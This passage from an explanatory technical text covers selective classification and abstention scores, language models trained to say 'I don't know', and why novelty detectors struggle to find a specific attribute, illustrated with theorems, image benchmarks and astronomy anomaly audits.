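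To approximate the ratio, Heng and Soh divide the training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. One of their scores, Δ-KNN, is the logarithm of an input's typical distance from its nearest misclassified neighbours minus the logarithm of its typical distance from its nearest correctly classified ones. If those distances are 4 and 2, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. For an input far from both groups, at distances of 104 and 102, the score is only about 0.02. Another score, Δ-MDS, uses Mahalanobis distance for the same comparison.

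They also add the logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, which Liang, Peng and Sun had proposed as a confidence score. Unlike softmax confidence, the margin ranks inputs the same way at every temperature. The table gives the AURC as a percentage for CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, and for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The altered images include sketches and distorted photographs of ImageNet's classes.

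| Score | CLIP, ordinary and altered images | CLIP, new classes added | ResNet-50, ordinary and altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 8.4 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Logit margin | 5.7 | 9.7 | 16.2 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9 | 9.1 | 25.3 |
| Δ-KNN with logit margin | 5.0 | 8.3 | 16.0 |

With CLIP, the combined score did best, but the margin alone gave most of the improvement on ordinary and altered images. With ResNet-50, Δ-KNN alone was far worse than softmax confidence, and adding it to the margin hardly helped. Gains on text were also small. On product reviews that differed from the training data, the best combination lowered the AURC to 13.6, from 13.9 with softmax confidence.

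The theory covers outsiders, but p_c and p_w are estimated only from in-task training images, so an outsider whose features resemble those of correctly classified cats will get a high score. The results on new classes show that outsiders don't always score high, at least with features from a network as broadly trained as CLIP.

A simpler distance score did worse than confidence in a small test in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026). Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 to 92.9% accuracy on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and measured how far each image's features lay from the average for its predicted class. That average included only correctly classified images, so the score did not compare images with past mistakes. The acceptance column shows how many test images each score accepted at a threshold chosen with 1,000 labelled images to guarantee at most 5% error.

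| Score | AUROC for detecting errors | Images accepted | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 0.923 | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance combined | 0.881 | 80.6% | 2.21% |

Softmax confidence also had an AUROC of 0.923, while distance alone had 0.822. With only 250 labelled images, neither distance nor the three-part combination could guarantee the 5% target. The test accounted for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which made each guarantee harder to obtain. Even a rule with no observed errors would have needed to accept at least 171 of the 250 images, and a few mistakes ranked among the most reliable predictions are enough to prevent this.

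Gogulapati used one network and one training run, and didn't test distorted images or images from outside the training task. The result therefore applies only to mistakes on ordinary images from the task, and a distance score could still be useful for detecting outside images such as aeroplanes.

### The gap between real and ideal abstention

A classifier that is right on 88 of 100 photographs could answer only those 88 if it ranked them all above the 12 it gets wrong. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a / c when c is higher. The cat-or-dog classifier in the earlier table was wrong on 5% of its answers at 80% coverage, so it fell 5 percentage points short of this ideal. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this shortfall the selective-classification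 gap and prove a five-term upper bound on it.

| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | The input doesn't determine the label | Repeated labelling, where the noise comes from labelling mistakes |
| Limited model | The classifier misses patterns that would identify the label | A larger model, or training on a stronger model's outputs |
| Ranking error | Some wrong answers get higher scores than correct ones | Ensembles, or scores that use internal features |
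| Small sample | Chance affects the threshold and the measured accuracy | More validation data |
| Imperfect training and changed inputs | Training stops short of the best solution, or the inputs no longer resemble the training data | Better optimisation and training for the new inputs |

Recalibration does little to reduce the ranking error because it barely changes the order of the scores, if at all. In tests with three networks, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most. The gap widened as Rabanser and Papernot distorted the test images more severely, and also when a cancer classifier received tissue images from a different hospital.

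The five terms in the gap aren't independent. For example, a larger model may also rank its answers better, so an operator can't always tell which term an improvement came from. Rabanser and Papernot leave the rejection of outside inputs to future work.

### Training language models to abstain

Developers can train a language model to say "I don't know" instead of applying a threshold to its answers. TruthRL, one such method, rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether such models abstain better or simply answer better. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting point, using a confidence threshold on the latter to make both answer the same share of questions. At coverage c, the error rate among the answers is

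r(c) = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate without abstention, and G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer. Suppose the starting model is wrong on 40% of questions, coverage is 70%, and 84% of the abstentions replace a wrong answer. The error rate on answered questions is then about 21% if training corrects no answers, and about 16% if G_ans is 5%.

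Across three language models and three collections of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced a wrong answer. The figure was only 59.5% when abstentions were chosen by a threshold on the starting model's token probabilities. It was 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between several sampled answers, so TruthRL had no advantage over this stronger confidence score in deciding when to abstain. Its remaining advantage, an average G_ans of 5.1%, came from better answers.

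Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and used a probe on the internal activations to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. However, it was lower than TruthRL's in only 17 of 27 comparisons. A separate threshold also lets an operator change the coverage without retraining the model. TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. All of these tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show how either approach handles requests outside the task.

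### Abstaining when the probability is unreliable

Sometimes the user needs a probability, not just a label. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of developing lung cancer. "No cancer" is probably the correct prediction, but a doctor who knows the risk may plan the patient's care differently. A classifier that abstains whenever the outcome is uncertain would withhold that figure. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) therefore proposes abstaining when the probability itself is unreliable.

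They pair a fixed model f, which estimates the probability that Y = 1 (for example, that a patient develops cancer within six years), with a selector g, which accepts an input when g(X) = 1. The pair is selectively calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = α, g(X) = 1) = α

for every probability α that the model gives to accepted inputs. Of the accepted patients with a predicted risk of 0.3, 30% should develop cancer. In the earlier example of 400 support chats and 200 unrelated messages with the same score of 0.9, a selector that rejected the unrelated messages would make the score accurate again. Chow's rule would then also have a valid probability to work with.

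To train the selector, Fisch and colleagues alter the training data in many ways, such as by distorting images, to create datasets on which the model's probabilities are wrong to different degrees. The selector learns to reject inputs for which the probabilities tend to be unreliable, while still accepting a minimum share of inputs, such as 80%. On image classification and lung cancer risk, the selector reduced one measure of calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with standard methods such as rejecting low-confidence inputs. It also reduced the error on kinds of alteration it hadn't seen in training, but Fisch and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed. A selector trained on distorted photographs of cats and dogs may have learned nothing that helps it reject a photograph of an aeroplane.

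## Why can novelty detection not find a specific attribute?

Some of the abstention rules above use a novelty score to recognise inputs from outside the task. Such a score is a poor way to find harmful messages, because a message can be unusual in many ways and most of them have nothing to do with harm. An operator might still want to use one because harmful messages are rare and novelty detection needs no labelled examples.

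### How novelty scores work

Suppose the reference collection is a month of ordinary support chats. The chats are 40 to 60 words long, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6. A new message has 80 words.

Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an input lies from the most similar reference examples. If the two longest reference chats have 58 and 60 words, the new message has an average distance of 21 from its two nearest neighbours. For images and longer texts, the detector usually measures distance between features computed by a neural network. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) describes a very simple detector that averaged these feature distances to the two nearest training images and beat the best methods of its time.

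A Gaussian density score fits a bell curve to the reference data and treats inputs with low density as unusual. The 80-word message lies 5 standard deviations above the mean, so its density is extremely low. With several features, this score is equivalent to the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, which accounts for features that vary together. For example, a number of questions that is unusual in a short chat may be ordinary in a long one.

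An isolation forest picks a feature at random, cuts its range at a random point, and repeats this until every example in a sample is alone. If the sample includes the 80-word message, the lengths run from 40 to 80. Half of all possible first cuts fall between 60 and 80 and isolate that message immediately, while a message in the middle needs at least two cuts. The forest repeats the process with many random trees and computes

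s(x) = 2^(−h(x) / c(n)),

where h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x and c(n) is the number expected for a sample of n examples. A score near 1 means that the input is easy to isolate, and an input that needs the expected number of cuts scores 0.5.

All three methods give the 80-word message a high score whether it is a threat or a detailed thank-you note, and they give a 50-word threat a low score.

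### Unusual items and harmful items

Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful. A novelty detector flags 5% of all messages and 10% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual (flagged) | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Typical (not flagged) | 90 | 9,410 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are right:

P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flagged) = 0.10 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.02.

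Only 2% of the flags are right, and the detector misses 90 of the 100 harmful messages. It still does better than chance, since 500 messages picked at random would include about 5 harmful ones. Even if the detector caught all 100 harmful messages among its 500 flags, only 20% of the flags would be right.

The benefit depends on the ratio P(flagged | harmful) / P(flagged), which is 2 here. If harmful messages are no more unusual than others, the ratio is 1, and the flagged messages are no more likely to be harmful than a random sample. The ratio can also be below 1. Fraudsters who copy the wording of ordinary support chats might have only 2% of their messages flagged, in which case a random sample of the same size would find more of them. The operator can't calculate the ratio from the novelty scores alone and needs some messages with known labels.

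Hoshen describes the aim of anomaly detection as finding things that are rare and interesting. Rarity has a mathematical definition, but what counts as interesting depends on the user. Ahmed and Courville similarly argue that detecting unusual inputs is too broad a task to be meaningful until someone specifies which differences matter.

### How irrelevant attributes hide the relevant one

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) prove in *No Free Lunch* that describing each input in more detail, to make sure the description includes the attribute of interest, eventually makes detection worse. In their example, an explorer inspects stones in a mine. One stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest. The more properties the explorer considers, the less an extreme value of any one property stands out.

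In the theorem, each item has d attributes. For normal items, the attributes are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anomalous items differ only in the first attribute, which has mean Δ. The detector is given the exact distribution of normal items and flags items that have low density under it.

The density of an item x under the normal distribution depends only on its squared distance from the centre,

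‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²,

so flagging low density means flagging items far from the centre. For normal items, each squared attribute has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The sum therefore has a mean of d and a variance of 2d, and is close to Gaussian when d is large. A threshold of d + y√(2d) then gives roughly the same false-positive rate for any large d. For a rate of 5%, y is about 1.64.

For anomalous items, the sum has a mean of d + Δ² and a variance of 2d + 4Δ². (The paper misprints the mean as 2d + Δ², but the integral in its proof uses the correct value.) The anomaly therefore raises the average by Δ², however many attributes there are, while the random spread of the sum grows in proportion to √d. For large d, this gives

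true-positive rate ≈ false-positive rate + (Δ² / √(2d)) × exp(−y²/2) / √(2π).

The second term is the detector's whole advantage over random flagging, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

The table shows exact results for a shift of 3 standard deviations and a false-positive rate of 5%. In the last column, 1% of items are assumed to be anomalous.

| Detector | Anomalies detected | Share of flags that are right |
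|---|---|---|
| Density, 1 attribute | 85% | 15% |
| Density, 10 attributes | 49% | 9% |
| Density, 100 attributes | 16% | 3% |
| Density, 1,000 attributes | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| One-sided test on the right attribute | 91% | 16% |

The one-sided test flags an item if its first attribute is above 1.64. It ignores any other attributes, so its result is the same with 1 attribute or 1,000. Even with only one attribute, it does better than the density score, because the density score also flags unusually low values, which make up half of its false positives. But using the one-sided test requires knowing which attribute matters and in which direction.

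With 1,000 attributes, the density score would detect 85% of anomalies only if they were shifted by about 11 standard deviations. Because the distribution is the same in every direction, a shift of 3 standard deviations in each of 14 attributes has the same effect as a shift of about 11 in one. Novelty detection can therefore work well when the property of interest changes many features at once.

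Reiss and colleagues show a similar effect in medical data. They used a nearest-neighbour score to detect diabetes, with healthy patients as the reference collection. They added eight measurements, such as glucose level and age, one at a time, most relevant first. The AUROC rose until the fourth measurement and fell with each one after that. Someone without labelled patients could not know the order or where to stop.

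The damage depends on how much irrelevant information there is. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) cites results from ADBench, a benchmark of anomaly detectors, in which adding irrelevant features equal to 50% of the original number lowered the AUROC of unsupervised methods by up to about 10%. The theorem also predicts a modest loss, since multiplying d by 1.5 reduces the advantage over random flagging by only about 18%.

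Real features don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly. Many are correlated, so 1,000 features may vary in far fewer than 1,000 independent directions, and the loss may be smaller than in the table. Reiss and colleagues expect the principle to hold for more complex distributions, but they haven't proved it. The theorem covers only density scores, but an isolation forest is likely to have a similar problem, because with 1,000 features only about one random cut in 1,000 uses the relevant feature.

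### What labels recover from the same features

A novelty detector could also fail because the features don't contain the relevant information. Reiss and colleagues tested this by applying two methods to the same features. One was a nearest-neighbour novelty score that used only normal images as its reference, and the other was a linear classifier trained on labelled normal and anomalous images. Most of the networks they tested had been trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for the simplest approach, DN2, which uses such a network without further training.

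The images show cars and faces. In one setting, a single value of an attribute, such as brown hair, is normal and every other value is anomalous. The other setting swaps these labels. The classifier's results were almost identical in both settings.

| Attribute | Novelty score, one normal value | Novelty score, one anomalous value | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.997 | 0.879 | 0.999 |
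| Horizontal viewing angle of car | 0.892 | 0.824 | 0.980 |
| Identity of face | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| Facial expression | 0.572 | 0.547 | 0.823 |
| Hair colour | 0.569 | 0.501 | 0.845 |
| Beard style | 0.576 | 0.610 | 0.915 |

When one hair colour was anomalous, the novelty score was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.501. The classifier reached 0.845, so the features contained information about hair colour. The novelty score couldn't separate hair colour from the other ways faces differ, such as pose, lighting and background.

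More informative features helped the classifier much more than the novelty score. With DINO, a larger network trained without labels, the classifier's AUROC for facial expression rose from 0.823 to 0.892, while the novelty score's rose only from 0.572 to 0.600. This fits the theorem, because such features add both relevant and irrelevant information, and only the classifier has labels to learn the difference from.

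The classifier had a large advantage because it trained on the same kinds of anomalies that were in the test. It might miss kinds that were absent from its training data. The experiment therefore shows how much a novelty score can miss in a given set of features, but it doesn't show that detectors trained on labelled anomalies can find kinds nobody has labelled.

### Why a better density model doesn't help

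A density model estimates p(x), which measures how common inputs like x are. To find an attribute, an operator needs the probability that x has it:

P(attribute | x) = P(attribute) × p(x | attribute) / p(x).

Detecting an attribute requires the ratio p(x | attribute) / p(x), and even a perfect density model gives only the denominator. For example, if two messages are equally common but one resembles known threats and the other resembles recipes, they have the same p(x) but very different values of p(x | threat). Li and colleagues make the same point about detecting outsiders, which requires the ratio p(x | outsider) / p(x).

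A simple example from their paper shows how the two aims can conflict. In-task inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while outsiders have a mean of 2 and the same spread. A model centred on 0 describes the in-task data perfectly, and flagging the inputs to which it assigns low probability gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred very far to the left describes the data very badly, but it ranks larger numbers as less likely, which raises the AUROC to about 0.92. If the outsiders had a mean of −2 instead, this model's AUROC would fall to about 0.08. The best model for detection therefore depends on where the outsiders are, which can't be determined from the in-task data.

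*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) identifies a further problem: density depends on how the data is described. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 10 centimetres, and every length is equally common. Side length and volume both give exactly correct densities for these cubes, but the densities differ. Measured by side length, all the cubes have the same density and none is unusual. Measured by volume, a 10-centimetre cube has one hundredth of the density of a 1-centimetre cube, because the same small range of side lengths covers a much wider range of volumes.

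In general, if an invertible function f converts one description into another, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|,

where the determinant of the Jacobian matrix J measures how much f stretches the space around x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable f can give the points almost any ranking. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible description in which the density of every point equals that score. Another description makes the density the same everywhere, which leaves nothing to call unusual. With two or more dimensions, it's even possible to swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

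They also give an example with coloured pixels. Most of the pixels are various shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A perfect density model flags only the dark grey pixels, because the white ones occupy such a small range of colours that their density equals that of the black ones. A person, however, would pick out the white pixels as anomalies.

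Few people would choose a description to mislead a detector, but camera settings, image compression and the choice of neural network all transform the data, and developers rarely choose them with the anomaly in mind. The proofs apply to continuous data, so they don't cover text directly. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the probability of a sentence similarly depends on how a program divides it into units.

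Experiments by Li and colleagues show that the problem also occurs with real images. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each ImageNet class, then worsened the fit by moving the model towards an equal spread in all directions. As the fit got worse, detection of classes outside ImageNet steadily improved. In another test, they trained models of different sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect pictures of animals and vehicles. The models that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse. An image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting nature photographs but failed badly on close-up textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

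A density model can also be accurate about distinctions that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, an accurate model of breeds assigns a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat. An operator looking for other animals would do better with a model that only distinguishes dogs from cats, but choosing that level of detail requires knowing what to look for.

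Another proposal is to test whether an input is typical in some overall property, instead of whether its density is high. The result also depends on which property is chosen. With a large number d of independent standard Gaussian attributes, almost every item lies about √d from the centre. An item at the centre is therefore highly atypical in its distance from the centre, but its average attribute value, 0, is typical.

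Some detectors are designed to use the in-task data to give less weight to irrelevant features. Li and colleagues tested two such methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, on vision transformers, a common type of image network. The methods performed little or no better than ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse. Neither matched the gain described earlier from using the outside images to choose features.

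A density ratio does not depend on how the data is described, because a change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out. But using a ratio requires the operator to specify what the anomalies look like, either with examples or with an explicit guess. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can do better than chance at distinguishing a known distribution from a completely unspecified one.

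### When novelty detection works

The same arguments explain why novelty detection sometimes works very well. The car-model result of 0.997 came from a network trained to distinguish objects, so a different car model probably changes many of the network's features at once, like the shift in 14 attributes above. Facial expressions are less useful for distinguishing objects, so the network may represent them less strongly. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that no single algorithm is best for every application, because performance depends on how well an algorithm's assumptions match the problem.

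People who understand an application can often supply these assumptions without labelled anomalies. Hoshen describes a detector for security cameras that uses only the type of object, its speed and the pose of any people. These features are broad guesses about what might be worth noticing, and they exclude most irrelevant variation, such as changes in light. The detector had the best results on the three most popular video collections. But those collections had informed the choice of features, so the results don't show how the detector would handle other kinds of event.

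Novelty detection can also work without such a narrow choice of features if the anomalies differ enough from the reference collection. Hoshen reports a test in which a detector used human proteins as its reference and identified virus proteins with an AUROC of 0.987. It needed no examples of viruses, which would be an advantage in detecting a virus that nobody had seen before.

The strongest reason to use novelty detection is that sometimes nobody can name the target. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after noticing that bacteria hadn't grown around a patch of mould, and he could hardly have labelled examples in advance. Searches for new phenomena in astronomy and for unknown attacks on computer networks have the same difficulty. But Hoshen considers scientific discovery much harder than the tasks that current methods can handle, because nobody knows which attributes will matter. As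 a simpler challenge, he asks which image in ImageNet is the most anomalous, a question with no obvious answer.

An operator looking for harmful messages can name the target, and people can recognise examples of it, so the operator has little reason to give up the information that labels provide.

### Naming what to ignore

Even without naming the target, an operator can name attributes that don't matter. *RED PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) gives the example of a detector of traffic violations. If all the bus drivers in the reference videos are men, the detector may flag a woman driving a bus lawfully. The operator can't list every possible violation, but does know that the driver's gender is irrelevant.

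The Red PANDA method needs a label for the irrelevant attribute on every reference image. It groups the images by that label and trains a network to tell images apart only within each group, so training does not reward the network for representing differences between groups. A second network is trained to reconstruct each image from the resulting features and the label, which encourages the first network to keep all the other information in the features. The novelty score is an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance.

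Cohen and colleagues tested whether this separates true anomalies from harmless novelties, such as a familiar car model seen from an angle missing from its reference images. The table compares AUROCs for Red PANDA and DN2, which receives no guidance.

| Images | True anomalies | Attribute to ignore | DN2 | Red PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | New car models | Camera angle | 0.916 | 0.980 |
| Toys | New objects | Camera angle | 0.768 | 0.943 |
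| Shoes | Slippers | Photo or sketch | 0.455 | 0.719 |

Without guidance, the detector tended to rank harmless shoe images as more anomalous than slippers. Red PANDA reversed this, but it still scored unfamiliar, harmless shoes as more anomalous than familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.711, where 0.5 would be ideal. DN2 did better on this measure, with an AUROC of 0.631.

Labels for an irrelevant attribute are often easy to get. For example, CLIP labelled the shoe images as photos or sketches with 99.97% accuracy. But Cohen and colleagues warn that methods of this kind work less well on natural images than on synthetic or carefully selected ones, and that results are likely to be worse if the groups differ too much in other respects.

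Each of these tests had one dominant irrelevant attribute. When there are many, an operator gains little by naming a few. In the theorem's example with 1,000 attributes, removing 10 irrelevant ones would barely raise the detection rate above 7.5%, and removing 900 would raise it only to 16%.

*Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the operator name attributes in words. To focus on hair colour, the operator writes descriptions such as "a photo of a person with brown hair" and others with black or blond hair. CLIP converts each description into a vector, and the differences between the vectors show which directions in CLIP's features represent hair colour. The method then keeps only those directions, or removes them if hair colour is irrelevant. Yun and colleagues note that ignoring attributes is generally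 harder than focusing on one, because the operator must remove every irrelevant attribute. They don't intend the method for users who have no idea which attributes matter.

Guiding a novelty detector towards the wrong attribute can work worse than giving it no guidance. Reiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise the normal values of one chosen attribute, then computed a novelty score from the networks' features. With the correct attribute, the AUROC for detecting an anomalous car model rose from 0.879 to 0.968. When they trained the network on viewing angle instead, it fell to 0.671. The features still contained the information needed to detect the anomaly, since a classifier with labels reached 0.980, but the novelty score no longer responded strongly to it. For hair colour, however, guidance based on beard style gave 0.542, slightly above the 0.501 without guidance. Naming attributes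 to ignore carries the same risk, because a method that removes an attribute can't detect anomalies in it.

Even correct guidance helps only if the detector follows it. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (Samele, Lomurno and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors that accept written instructions about images of manufactured products. Some instructions asked for defects in one part only, such as the green wire in a cable. The reported AUROC was 0.903 when all the normal images were free of defects. It fell to 0.663 when the normal images also included products with defects in other parts, which a detector following the instruction would have ignored. The three detectors had AUROCs of 0.712, 0.505 and 0.315 on photographs of electrical panels, with prompts that named the component to check.

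## What do novelty detectors flag in practice, and what do labels add?

Reiss and colleagues' theorem on irrelevant attributes implies that most of what a novelty detector flags will be unrelated to the attribute someone wants to find. To test this, researchers need to know what each flagged item is. Astronomers inspect the flagged items one at a time, while researchers who study network security and language models usually plant the anomalies themselves.

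### An audit of unusual stars

The Zwicky Transient Facility is a survey telescope in California that repeatedly photographs the northern sky. A light curve records an object's brightness over time. Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3*, searched 2.25 million light curves from three regions of the sky for unusual ones. They described each light curve with 42 features, such as the size of its variation and the strength of any regular cycle, and ran three or four detectors in each region, including an isolation forest. An expert then examined the 40 highest-scoring objects from each detector, 277 in total after removing duplicates.

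| Region | Flagged | Artefacts | Already catalogued | Uncatalogued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda galaxy | 101 | 80 (79%) | 14 | 7 |
| Away from the Milky Way's disc | 113 | 95 (84%) | 10 | 8 |
| In the Milky Way's disc | 63 | 13 (21%) | 42 | 8 |
| All three | 277 | 188 (68%) | 66 (24%) | 23 (8%) |

The artefacts came from the measurement process, not the stars. Their causes included satellite tracks, defective columns in the camera and cosmic rays. In one case, glare from a bright variable star spread over three neighbouring sources, so all four seemed to brighten and fade together. In another, an asteroid passed in front of a faint star and looked like a brief flare. These light curves were still unusual, so the detectors had worked as designed.

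The 23 uncatalogued objects included four likely supernovae, a probable flare on a red dwarf and six pairs of stars that eclipse each other. The detectors needed no examples of any of these, and they narrowed 2.25 million objects to 277, few enough for an expert to check. But the audit had no random sample for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better than chance the detectors did.

Malanchev and colleagues also planted 15 artificial light curves in the data for each region. In the Andromeda region, 13 of them were among the 32 highest-ranked objects. But one modelled on a real pulsating star in an eclipsing pair ranked only 408th, far below anything the expert examined. The lowest-ranked of the 15 was a star of constant brightness with random noise. That ranking is reasonable because its light curve is about as ordinary as one can be, but an interesting object with a similar light curve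 would be just as hard to find.

The group behind the audit, SNAD, calls anything with a high novelty score an outlier, and reserves "anomaly" for an object of scientific interest. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026), in *SNAD*, include three kinds of anomaly:

- phenomena that no theory predicted, such as gamma-ray bursts, which satellites built to detect nuclear tests discovered in the 1960s
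- phenomena that theory predicts but nobody has confirmed, such as primordial black holes
- rare examples of known types, such as unusually bright supernovae

Whether an outlier counts as an anomaly also depends on the expert and the task. A supernova specialist may overlook an oddity in a pulsating star that a specialist in such stars would spot at once. SNAD later treated artefacts as the anomalies when it searched for them to build a training set for other detectors.

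The expert's verdicts also served as labels. In the Andromeda region, Malanchev and colleagues found that two features were enough to separate most artefacts from real objects. The artefacts had weak regular cycles, and their brightness varied far more than the measurement errors could explain. Both features were among the original 42, but the astronomers needed the verdicts to learn which combination indicated an artefact.

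### Learning from the expert's verdicts

Active anomaly detection uses each verdict as soon as the expert gives it. Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues (2019), in *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*, tested a version based on an isolation forest. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary isolation forest. The random cuts in each tree divide the data into small regions called leaves. An item's score is a weighted sum over the leaves it falls into, and all leaves start with the same weight.
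2. Show the expert the item with the highest score.
3. If the expert calls it an anomaly, keep the weights and show the next item.
4. If the expert calls it ordinary, adjust the weights and rank the remaining items again.
5. Repeat until the expert has checked as many items as the budget allows.

In simplified form, the adjustment chooses the weights w that minimise

average of max(0, q − s) over labelled anomalies + average of max(0, s − q) over labelled ordinary items + ‖w − w₀‖²,

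where s is an item's score, q is the score that separates anomalies from ordinary items, and w₀ is the set of equal starting weights. The first two terms penalise anomalies that score too low and ordinary items that score too high. The last term keeps the weights close to their starting values, so a few verdicts can't completely change the ranking. In the support-chat example, if the 80-word message is a harmless thank-you note, the leaves that contain long messages lose weight and other long messages move down the list.

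Ishida and colleagues tried this on 1,999 objects from a public supernova catalogue that also contains some other objects. Two specialists checked 40 objects from each method and found 2 anomalies with random selection, 6 with a plain isolation forest and 11 with feedback. One of the 11 looked anomalous because of faulty measurements in the catalogue, so 10 may be a fairer count.

The researchers also ran a larger test on 7,223 simulated light curves, for which they knew the true classes. Each method selected 145 objects. There were three types of anomaly: binary microlensing, in which the gravity of two stars magnifies the light of a star behind them; pair-instability supernovae, which are predicted explosions of very massive stars; and 91bg supernovae, a faint, red type.

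| Method | Microlensing (45 in the data) | Pair-instability (184) | 91bg (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Isolation forest | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Forest with feedback | 5 | 112 | 0 |

Feedback raised the number of anomalies found from 11 to 117, but the whole gain came from the most common type. With feedback, the method found slightly fewer microlensing events than the plain forest, and no 91bg supernovae. When only microlensing counted as an anomaly, it found 11 events instead of 5. Feedback therefore directs the search towards whatever the expert confirms most often, and a rarer target may need a separate search.

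Even with feedback, most flags can be wrong. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues describe a search of about 26.5 million light curves in which astronomers inspected 2,100 outliers chosen by this method. Of these, 104 (5%) looked like supernovae, and 57 of the 104 were new.

### Three ways to use the same feedback

Sreejith and Nichol (2026), in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, compared three methods that all learn from verdicts:

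- PineForest keeps the trees in an isolation forest that isolate confirmed anomalies faster than ordinary items, and replaces the others with new random trees.
- Astronomaly starts with novelty scores from an isolation forest. The user rates items from 0 to 5, and a second model predicts ratings for the rest. Predictions count for more near items that the user has already rated.
- Protege also learns from ratings, but it doesn't need a novelty score. It recommends items with a high predicted rating and some whose rating is very uncertain.

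The researchers gave each method 100 verdicts, one at a time, on each of two collections. The targets were variable stars in 430,431 light curves and merging or disturbed galaxies in 283,354 galaxy images.

| Found among the first 100 items | Protege | PineForest | Astronomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable stars | 83 | 78 | 38 |
| Uncatalogued candidates among them | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| Artefacts among the light curves | 14 | 20 | 54 |
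| Disturbed galaxies | 19 | 70 | 29 |

Protege was best on light curves and worst on galaxies, so a method's performance on one dataset does not reliably predict its performance on another. The best method also depends on the aim, since Protege found the most variable stars but the fewest uncatalogued ones. Sreejith and Nichol then examined the next 100 light curves that each method recommended without further training. Of Astronomaly's 100, 97 were artefacts, so training on 100 labels had not stopped it from recommending faulty data.

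The comparison didn't include a detector without feedback, so it can't show how much the feedback helped. But Protege and Astronomaly started from the same isolation-forest ranking, so the gap between 83 and 38 comes from how they used the feedback.

Both methods that begin with a novelty score did better than Protege in the galaxy test, which is surprising given why Protege was developed. Lochner (2026) explains in *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* that features learned by a neural network often group odd galaxies in the middle of the data instead of at its edges. A novelty score will miss them there, but a method that learns directly from ratings can find them. The galaxy test used mostly such learned features. Disturbed galaxies may have stood out more in these features than the odd galaxies Lochner describes, or Protege may need more than 100 ratings.

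### Attacks on computer networks

Security researchers have long hoped to catch previously unseen attacks with novelty detectors, which flag traffic that differs from the usual pattern. A new program, a misconfigured printer or a sudden rush of visitors can also produce unusual traffic, so an operator still has to decide whether flagged traffic is an attack. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), described this as a "semantic gap" between what the detector reports and what the operator needs to know.

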